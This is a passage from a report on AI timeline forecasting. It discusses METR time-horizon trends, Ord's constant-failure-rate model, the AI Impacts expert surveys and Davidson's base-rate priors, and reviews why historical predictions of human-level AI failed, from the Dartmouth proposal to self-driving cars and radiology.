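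Kokotajlo requires 80% success, so his threshold is higher than the same length in the table. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is in the middle of the range Kwa and colleagues found, and it doubles every four months, it reaches one year in late April 2029 and three years in November 2029. In the same update, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. By this simple arithmetic, that change alone would bring the three-year date forward by about 17 months, much more than the new threshold does.

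His published median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The new date is almost a year earlier than steady doubling from 12 hours would give. The AI Futures Project's model also allows for AI speeding up research and for each doubling being easier than the last.

### Is the trend faster than exponential?

A trend is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before, instead of the same time as in an exponential trend. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that the trend must eventually become superexponential, because some future AI will outperform people at tasks of every length. That AI's horizon would be infinite, which an exponential trend can never reach.

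Suppose that the first doubling after February 2026 takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite in June 2029. It would reach one work-year in November 2027 and 100 work-years in about September 2028, compared with July 2028 and October 2030 if every doubling took four months. The choice of threshold therefore matters little, since raising it from one work-year to 100 adds only about 10 months.

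A forecaster can accept the argument about infinity and still use an exponential trend for the next few years, because the argument doesn't establish when the doublings start to shorten. Part of the disagreement is about what long tasks require. A two-year software project may require few skills that a one-year project doesn't, in which case later doublings should be easier. But long projects involve learning on the job and remembering why colleagues made a decision months ago. If current systems lack those abilities, the horizon could stall until someone develops them.

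Doubling times since 2023 and 2024 are shorter than the average since 2019, which could reflect either a superexponential trend or a single change in training methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures, apparently beginning with the release of reasoning models in 2024, which favours a single change. The AI Futures Project itself calls the question confusing and lets users of its model choose an exponential or even slower trend. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had listed the dispute among the main weaknesses of forecasting from horizons, because different trends can produce vastly different dates. They also gave some weight to forecasts from revenue and from how much AI speeds up coding, and found that all three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder.

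### Ord's constant failure rate

Toby Ord proposed a simple account of why AI fails at longer tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposes that an AI has the same chance of making a fatal error in each minute of human-equivalent work. Its chance of completing a task then falls by half with each additional stretch of the same length, just as a radioactive substance decays:

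chance of success = 2^(−t ÷ h)

In the model, an AI with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks, 25% of eight-hour tasks and 12.5% of 12-hour tasks. The model also fixes the ratios between horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon is log₂(1 ÷ 0.8), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an AI with a 12-hour horizon could do only ten-minute tasks with 99% reliability.

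Ord's ratio roughly fits some models. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, where the ratio would predict an 80% horizon of 18 minutes. The ratio fits Claude Opus 4.5 badly. That model had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original suite, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. The next table compares Ord's curve with a logistic curve that passes through both measured points.

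| Task length | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |
| 48 hours | 0.1% | 21% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was less reliable on short tasks than Ord's model predicts and, according to the logistic curve, much more capable on long ones. The figures for long tasks are less certain because METR had few tasks of that length.

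One possible explanation is that the AI's failure rate varies between kinds of task. For example, an AI might have a 50% horizon of 40 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon would be about four hours and its 80% horizon about 42 minutes, well below the 77 minutes that Ord's ratio predicts. It would succeed on 38% of 16-hour tasks, but almost all of those successes would be on the kind it is good at. An AI that lacked a capacity needed for one kind of work could show the same pattern. Its average horizon could grow quickly while that work remained out of reach.

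Errors within a task may also be less independent than in Ord's model. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which models that did not reason before answering were more likely to make mistakes after earlier ones, while one reasoning model's accuracy stayed fairly stable over 100 turns. An AI that notices and repairs its mistakes would do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate implies.

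Some of the gap may come from the measurements. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizons of recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, lay close to a straight line while the 50% horizons rose steeply. They suspected that noise had inflated the 50% estimates. Fithian's flat range is a separate problem for the 80% horizons. If two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, a small change in its success rate can greatly change a 27-minute horizon.

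Whatever its cause, the gap affects forecasts of when AI will complete tasks reliably. Moving from 50% to 80% success takes 1.6 doublings using Ord's ratio, but 3.4 using the ratio METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5. At four months per doubling, the wait is seven months with Ord's ratio and 14 with METR's.

### METR's analysis of messiness

Length leaves out much of what makes a task hard, so Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks for messiness. Their results suggest that messiness lowers AI's success rate without slowing its improvement, and they saw no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

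The transcripts of failed attempts help explain the lower scores. OpenAI's o1 repeated a failed action in only 2 of 32 failed runs, compared with 12 of 31 for an older version of GPT-4, so it was much better at adapting to its mistakes. Agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to look for information they hadn't been given.

This is evidence against the view that messy work will hold AI back for decades, but it comes from a narrow range of tasks. None required an AI to cooperate or compete with other agents, and very few carried a severe penalty for mistakes. The comparison also covers only models up to early 2025, before most of the recent growth in reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks that a computer can check. Epoch AI cautions that progress on tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up as much as progress in programming and mathematics.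 Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November update. OpenAI reports that its agents, working on the company's own research in October 2026, completed only an estimated 46% of tasks of two to four hours without help.

Slower improvement on messy tasks would delay timelines much more than a lower current score on them. Suppose AI had a one-hour horizon on messy tasks in February 2026, when its measured horizon on METR's tasks was 12 hours. If both horizons double every four months, AI reaches a one-work-year horizon on messy tasks in about October 2029, 14 months later than on METR's tasks. If the messy-task horizon doubles every eight months instead, it reaches one work-year in May 2033.

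## What do surveys, forecasting panels and historical base rates say?

Forecasters who extend a trend have to decide how much computation, or how long a time horizon, a milestone requires. Survey respondents can name a year directly and allow for any obstacle they think the trends miss. If missing capacities are going to delay AI, survey answers from the people who build it ought to reflect that. In a third method, forecasters ignore the technology and look at how often comparable research efforts have succeeded.

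### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest survey. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so they predate every model released in 2025 and 2026. It invited people who had published in 2023 at any of six leading venues, including the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that 19,874 invitations brought 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

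| Wave | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In eight years, the forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI went from 45 years away to 18. The date itself moved 19 years earlier, with 13 years of that shift occurring between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released in that period, and AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two venues to six in 2023.

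Some respondents give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, while others give its probability within fixed numbers of years. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. The survey's estimate of 2047 is the year in which the average reaches 50%, though it may not be a year that any respondent gave. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

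Suppose a researcher gives an AI milestone a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 17% within 20 and 30% within 50. Her answers stop short of 50%, so an analyst has to extend her curve to estimate her median. Two standard curves, the Weibull and the lognormal, match her answers to within a percentage point, but the Weibull reaches 50% after about 120 years and the lognormal after about 150. People also tend to give later dates when a question fixes the years and asks for probabilities than when it fixes the probabilities and asks for years.

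A low response rate would bias the results if people with strong views about AI were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes efforts to limit this and compares the 15% response rate of the 2023 wave with 4% in a larger survey by another group. AI Impacts has less control over who publishes at the six venues from which it draws its sample. The leading AI companies now publish less there, so the sample probably contains too few of their researchers, who see new models first.

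### Why do tasks and occupations give such different dates?

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the HLMI question covers every task and the FAOL question covers every occupation. Both include instructions to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

Under a literal reading of the definitions, full automation of labor (FAOL) can hardly come much later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because deciding how to combine a job's tasks is itself a task. Yet in every wave, the years by which respondents gave each a 50% chance were decades apart. For the 2023 wave, Grace and her colleagues report 10% years that are much closer, 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. Each participant received only part of a long questionnaire, and 1,714 of the 2,778 answered the HLMI question, so the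 two dates come largely from different people. Few individuals can have contradicted themselves, but the group's answers were inconsistent, which AI Impacts remarked happens "as always".

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a long delay, but it conflicts with the instruction to think about feasibility. Some respondents may have considered deployment anyway, since it is hard to imagine machines replacing all human judges without wondering whether the public would allow it.

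The explanation most relevant to this report is that occupations combine tasks in ways a list of tasks doesn't show. Parts of the questionnaire encourage a narrow reading of "task" by asking, for example, when AI will build a payment-processing site from scratch, or write a song that listeners can't distinguish from a popular musician's new one. A researcher who understands "every task" as a long list of such items could expect machines to complete the list by 2047 but still fail as surgeons. A surgeon has to notice during an operation that the plan is wrong, revise it, redirect the team and remember the lesson for the next patient. On this reading, 2047 is the forecast for when machines will have the separate capacities, and 2116 is the forecast for when they will be able to use them together.

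The questionnaire could also have produced the gap, even if no respondent held that belief. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint on the 2023 wave, identifies two differences between the questions besides the definitions. One is that the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question doesn't. A respondent who sees a 30% chance that war or regulation stops AI research for good would therefore give a later median for FAOL, even if she thought the two milestones were identical. Her FAOL median would be the year in which her forecast assuming no disruption reached 71%, because 0.7 × 71% is about 50%.

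The other difference is that respondents to the FAOL question first estimate when machines could take over several particular occupations, including one they expect to be among the last. Having just thought about a job that is so hard to automate, they will probably give a later date than people who haven't considered any particular job.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates has nearly halved since 2022. If combining the capacities took a fixed time, the gap should have stayed about the same as both dates came closer. The ratio has stayed fairly constant. Measured from the year of each survey, FAOL was 3.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024. A stable habit in how people respond to the two wordings could produce that pattern. So could a sincere belief that occupations are about four times as hard to automate, if researchers then decided that AI was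 progressing faster and shortened both waits in proportion.

AI Impacts could test the effect of the wording by swapping the introductions. Half the respondents would think about particular occupations before the HLMI question, and half would receive the assumption of undisrupted science before the FAOL question. If the gap nearly disappeared, the wording would be responsible. If most of it remained, that would suggest that researchers do see a real difference between occupations and tasks. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey team still finds it unclear why the gap is so large.

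The FAOL date is currently weak evidence that complexity adds half a century. A sceptic who cites 2098 has to explain why the same population gave 2042 for a milestone that already includes every task. Citing only 2042 is no better, because the two answers are incompatible. The surveys do show that experts' dates depend heavily on whether they are thinking about tasks or jobs, and most capability tests consist of tasks.

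### Panels, polls and markets

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents forecasts that a standing panel gave in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

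People often quote 2050 without stating the assumption it depends on. The median expert answers were an 80% chance that the assumption holds and a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 if it does. Multiplying them gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The unconditional median is therefore later than 2050, in the year when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). This is an approximation, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

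The panel's date of 2050 is later than the AI Impacts date of 2042, which is odd because the AI Impacts answers were given more than a year earlier and HLMI includes physical work, such as plumbing and surgery, that the panel's AGI leaves out. The 90th-percentile requirement may account for some of the difference. The panel's definition also refers to occupations, and if that wording alone makes people give later dates, it made the panel's date later too, as it did with FAOL.

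The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But the median year by which experts gave an eight-hour horizon a 50% chance was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so if AI reached eight hours in the middle of 2030, the horizon would take nearly three years to double. The two expert medians may come from different people, but many experts seem either to expect a sharp slowdown after 2026 or not to have worked out what their short-term forecast implied.

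An earlier project at the institute gave forecasters more opportunity to notice such problems. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about catastrophic risks, discussing them in several stages. In most surveys, each person answers once and never has to defend the answer.

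A looser definition of AGI can make the estimated date decades earlier. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers online, defining AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years and 19.4% expected one in three to five years. In total, 66% thought AGI already existed or would exist within five years.

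Yet 52.4% of the same researchers said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% of the sample must therefore believe both that a breakthrough is necessary and that AGI will arrive within five years or already has. The poll is too small to support strong conclusions about the field, but it shows that people can believe AI lacks something fundamental and still expect AGI soon. Their forecasts also depend on how long they expect the breakthrough to take.

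*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s. Traders profit from being right, which discourages careless answers. The incentive is weaker for distant dates, since a trader who correctly bets that AGI won't arrive before 2045 may wait two decades to be paid. A market also needs a rule for deciding whether the event has happened, and traders forecast whether that rule will be met. If the rule relies on a fixed set of tests, AI could pass them long before it could do a surgeon's job.

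Leaders of the AI companies expect faster progress than any of the institute's groups, and Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert predicts much less than they do. Company leaders know about unreleased systems, but they also raise money from investors who hope those systems will soon be very powerful. Legg, at least, had settled on the late 2020s before he co-founded DeepMind, so he didn't first choose his date to raise money for it. The leaders' dates for AGI are hard to compare with the panel's unless they define the term as exactly as the institute does, and few people use the institute's definition.

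### Davidson's base rates

All these answers depend on what people think of current AI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asks what someone should believe if they know only that researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956 without success. Most people date the field to the Dartmouth workshop that year. By AGI he means computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He calls the approach semi-informative because it uses the record of other research efforts but ignores how capable AI has become.

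Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model as a sequence of trials. In the simplest version, each year is one trial, and every trial has the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, the forecaster estimates that chance at 1 in N. Each failure lowers her estimate slightly, and after n failures she gives the next year a chance of 1 in (N + n).

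With a first-year chance of 1 in 300 and 70 failed years, from 1956 to 2026, the chance for the next year is 1 in 370. The probability that the next ten years all fail is

369/370 × 370/371 × 371/372 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

because every other number cancels. The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/379, or 2.6%. For any period of m years it is

chance of success = m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

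Seventy years of failure have lowered the yearly chance of AGI only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, because someone who began with such a low expectation shouldn't be very surprised that it hasn't arrived yet. The start date matters little for the same reason. If serious attempts began in 2012, when neural networks started to win image-recognition contests, the ten-year chance is 3.1%.

The initial estimate matters much more. Davidson based it on other technologies that a serious research field had set out to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and how long mathematicians took to resolve well-known conjectures.

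| First-year chance | Chance in the next ten years after 70 failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 12.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |

The top row is Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional formula for estimating the chance of success when you know nothing about it. It would have given the Dartmouth researchers even odds of building AGI within a year.

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort because AI research uses far more people and computers now than it did in 1956, so Davidson also counts trials by researcher-years and by computation. Suppose that each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the computation used for the largest training run, with the percentage chosen so that an average year since 1956 contained one trial. If the next decade contains four times as many of these increases as an average past decade, it has 40 trials instead of ten, and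 the chance of success rises to 40/409, or 9.8%. If it contains only twice as many, the chance is 20/389, or 5.1%.

Counting every researcher-year as equally valuable raises the figure further. If the number of researchers has always grown by 10% a year and continues to, the next decade will contain 1.6 times as many researcher-years as the previous 70 years combined. If the effort of an average past year counts as one trial, the next decade contains 112 trials and the chance of AGI is 23%. If the much smaller effort of 1956 counts as one trial, the chance is 61% with the same workforce.

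A LessWrong commenter raised a similar objection under a copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*. He argued that a "first trial" for AGI isn't clearly defined, that nobody can give it a sensible probability, and that the model is therefore useless. He is right that the choice is partly arbitrary, but the model can still be useful because a forecaster can try a range of reasonable choices and see which conclusions hold across them.

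Davidson did this, and his central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. Other plausible choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%. For the same period, the calendar-year model with a first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives 4.2%. He also considered the possibility that AGI is impossible, which lowers the estimate, and a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements. In that version, early failures lower the estimate less, because there was little reason to expect all the achievements within a few decades.

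### What happens to a base rate when there is specific evidence?

Under the calendar-year model, AGI was slightly more likely to arrive in the ten years after 1976 (3.0%) than in the ten years after 2026 (2.6%). A forecaster who doesn't adjust the 2.6% ignores the progress AI made between those dates. No program in 1976 could hold a conversation about an arbitrary subject, whereas the best measured AI in February 2026 had a 12-hour time horizon.

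A forecaster can use Bayes' theorem to update the base rate on recent AI progress. She estimates how many times as likely that progress would be if AGI were going to arrive within ten years as if it weren't, and multiplies the prior odds by that factor. A base rate of 10/379 gives prior odds of 10 to 369. If the factor is 20, the odds become 200 to 369, a probability of about 35%.

| Prior chance in the next ten years | Evidence 5 times as likely if AGI is near | 20 times | 100 times |
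|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 12% | 35% | 73% |
| 9.8% | 35% | 68% | 92% |

The base rate still matters unless the evidence is very strong. Two forecasters who agree that the evidence multiplies the odds by 20 will end up at 35% and 68% if they count trials differently. Forecasters must also avoid counting the same fact twice. The 9.8% in the lower row already assumes fast growth in computation, so that growth can't also be part of the evidence.

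A forecaster worried about missing capacities can use a base rate without listing them, because whatever made AGI difficult, including obstacles nobody has identified, contributed to the 70 years of failure. But the record of failure doesn't show how many of those obstacles remain. Someone who thinks AI still lacks memory, planning and learning on the job can start from the same 2.6% as someone who thinks it lacks only scale. They will disagree about the multiplying factor, because the first would expect rapid gains on tests even if AGI were still several decades away.

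## Why did early predictions of human-level AI fail?

Davidson's base-rate model counts every year since 1956 as a failure, regardless of the cause. People who expect human-level AI to take decades often explain the failures by saying that the founders of the field underestimated how complex intelligence is, and that today's forecasters are repeating the mistake. They mostly cite a few famous predictions from the 1950s and 1960s. Some were as wrong as their reputation suggests, but others named no date or came with qualifications that later writers dropped, and a journalist may have invented one.

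### The Dartmouth proposal

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) planned the 1956 workshop as a two-month study by ten people. They had little working software to build on. Minsky had made a machine that simulated learning in networks of nerve cells, and several groups had partial results on how such networks might form concepts. The proposal started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". McCarthy and his colleagues thought the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", rather than the speed or memory of computers.

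In the Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy and his coauthors hoped for "a significant advance" on one or more problems, such as using language or forming abstractions. They gave no date for human-level AI, though people sometimes cite the proposal as a forecast that ten men would solve AI in a summer. The workshop still disappointed McCarthy. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, cites McCarthy's explanation fifty years later that "AI is harder than we thought".

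### Simon and Newell's ten years

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) published a speech that Herbert Simon had given in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

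Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) includes extracts describing the achievements Simon relied on. Simon, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written a program that found proofs in mathematical logic. Another program had learned to tell two written characters apart, and others played checkers fairly well, designed small electric motors and composed music. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few", but he inferred that machines would soon handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He expected this in the "visible future", which is too vague to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser found that such vagueness was common in old long-range forecasts.

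Simon and Newell distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve with known methods, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. They accepted that most executive decisions were closer to the ill-structured kind, but they wrongly thought the new programs could nearly solve such problems. Finding a proof in logic is weak evidence that a program could draft the policy, because a proof has exact rules and a definite end.

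Chess also has exact rules, which is why researchers chose it. Claude Shannon, who later co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, liked the game's sharply defined moves and goal, as he explained in *Programming a computer for playing chess*, first presented in 1949. He also thought that skilled play was generally regarded as thinking. According to a history Muehlhauser quotes, young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human intellect. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, but it could do little except play chess.

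Simon never thought he had been badly wrong. In an email printed in Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. Newell's later career suggests a less favorable view. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), he increasingly worked on the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept the early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind, and was still working on generality more than thirty years later.

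### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often cite it from *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965), but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. Simon made the prediction while distinguishing what machines could do from what employers would use them for. Suppose computers are 1,000 times as fast as bookkeepers at arithmetic, but 100 times as fast as stenographers at taking dictation. Simon expected employers to use the computers for bookkeeping and hire relatively more stenographers, even though the machines were better at both jobs.

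*Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) recounts that Simon expected machines to match the brain's problem-solving within a decade but considered them "much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs". He was right that perceptual and physical abilities would take longer, a pattern that resembles what people now call Moravec's paradox. Langlois thinks Simon's forecast of how people and machines would divide their work held up remarkably well.

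Simon sounds more sensible in the full passage than in the quotation, but his prediction was still wrong. He expected machines to be technically able to do any human job by about 1980. By then, they still couldn't solve problems flexibly outside a narrow set of rules, which was the ability he thought they were closest to achieving.

### Minsky's generation

In 1967 Marvin Minsky listed machines that played games, learned to play them, handled abstract mathematics and dealt with ordinary-language expressions. He concluded that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 years, he was predicting that researchers would substantially solve AI by 1992. By then computers still couldn't reliably understand an ordinary conversation or recognise everyday objects. Claude Shannon had identified part of the difficulty in 1963, when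 he wrote that first-rate translation would require some primitive notion of meaning and that this might take significant innovation.

An even bolder prediction, attributed to Minsky in *Life* magazine in 1970, is poor evidence of what he believed. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser couldn't find the rebuttal, but he found plenty of reasons to distrust the article. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described the robot Shakey as nearly ready to explore the Moon, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. One of Shakey's developers said that nobody had demonstrated anything for Darrach during his visit.

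In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an "explosion" of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed back the date for a machine far more intelligent than any person by 16 years, to about 1994, give or take ten years.

### Dreyfus and the first step

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI researchers were misreading their early successes. They assumed that intelligent activities differ only in complexity, so they took a program that solved a simple problem to be partway to solving a hard one. Writers later called this the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus compared it to climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the Moon. The climber is closer, but needs a different method to get much further.

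Dreyfus thought programs lacked three human abilities. The first, which he called fringe consciousness, lets a chess player stay vaguely aware of the whole board and notice a promising area before calculating any moves. The second is picking out what is essential in a problem, and the third is understanding an ambiguous sentence without first resolving every possible meaning. He thought activities that need these abilities would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, for which the human brain was the only prototype.

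AI researchers mostly ignored or mocked Hubert Dreyfus. Seymour Papert's reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, has a section called "Computers Can't Play Chess" followed by "Nor Can Dreyfus". Muehlhauser expected to side with the researchers, but after reading Dreyfus's report he decided that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found Dreyfus careless with words, because Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could never do something when he meant a computer programmed with the symbolic rules of his time.

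Because of that carelessness, Dreyfus was wrong if taken literally, since modern neural networks run on digital computers and handle ambiguous language well. His narrower claim, that adding more hand-written rules wouldn't produce these abilities, looks right. He meant that researchers needed another kind of method, whereas sceptics usually take him to mean that researchers had underestimated how much of the same work remained.

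### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for a British funding body in 1973. He blamed many of the field's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search as a problem gets larger.

If a robot has ten possible actions at each step of a plan, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 three-step plans, and each extra step multiplies the number by ten. The table shows how long it would take to check every plan at a million plans a second. The last two columns assume that the robot can somehow discard seven of the ten actions at every step.

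| Steps | Plans with 10 actions | Time | Plans with 3 actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.001 seconds | 27 | almost none |
| 12 | 10^12 | 12 days | 531,441 | 0.5 seconds |
| 20 | 10^20 | 3 million years | 3.5 billion | 58 minutes |

A demonstration with three steps would look impressive but give almost no evidence about a task with twenty. Faster hardware helps little. If each step multiplies the possibilities by ten, a computer 1,000 times as fast can search only three steps further in the same time. If computers double in speed every two years, it takes 53 years before a 20-step search runs as quickly as a 12-step search did at the start.

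Discarding bad actions helps far more, but the robot needs a way to identify them. McCarthy and colleagues noted in 1955 that trying every answer in order is inefficient and that a program needs some way to avoid it. They knew about the combinatorial explosion but underestimated how much knowledge a program needs to control it. Programmers could write a formula that roughly scored chess positions, but nobody could write one for half-finished sick-leave policies.

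### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. By then companies had begun to use expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. The first commercially successful one, R1, configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Japan's planners inferred that much faster machines, drawing logical conclusions from much larger stores of knowledge, could converse, translate and give expert advice. The project built fast parallel computers but ended in 1992 without achieving those broad abilities.

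*Fortune* observed in 1984 that expert systems couldn't learn from experience or find patterns in confusing data. Specialists had to supply each rule, and the programs had no general knowledge to use when a case fell outside the rules. Expert systems are a good example of people mistaking one capacity for several, but a weaker example of a failed prediction of human-level AI, because Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow products. Senior researchers were already worried about that excitement, and in 1984 they held a panel to warn colleagues about an "AI winter", a collapse in support after exaggerated promises.

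### Self-driving cars

Car companies made similar predictions after neural networks became good at recognising images. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce cars without steering wheels for ride services in 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. Engineers could already show cars that drove themselves for long stretches, which made it easy to assume that the remaining work was only refinement.

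A self-driving car has to be extremely reliable. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash for every 80 million miles, so a car that made a fatal mistake once in a million miles would drive 99.9999% of miles safely and still be about 80 times as dangerous as a human driver. The remaining mistakes tend to happen in unusual situations, where the car has to combine perception with a guess about what other people will do.

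Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. By early 2026 it was reporting more than 400,000 rides a week in several American cities. Its cars still sometimes need help from remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many of them sent requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that some blocked the road. The industry's dates were too early, but a limited service arrived years late rather than decades late. No car can yet drive anywhere a person can, in any weather.

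### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals use AI to flag urgent scans and draft parts of reports, but they still train and employ radiologists. In 2025 Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American radiology programmes had offered a record number of training places that year.

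Hinton's prediction failed partly for technical reasons. Many radiology programs detected only one or two conditions, and some did worse in hospitals whose scans differed from those used in training. But AI has done well on parts of the work Hinton meant. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, it reduced the number of scan readings by 44% while detecting at least as many cancers. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

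The prediction also failed because reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, supervise it, discuss the result with other doctors and sometimes perform procedures. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which reading images took only 36% of their time. If AI took over all the reading and nothing else, the same staff could handle 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.6 times, as many cases. A 56% rise in demand for scans would then be enough to keep every radiologist employed. Rules on who may sign a report and who is liable for a mistake also protect the job, but they aren't evidence of how hard it is to automate.

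### How typical were the famous predictions?

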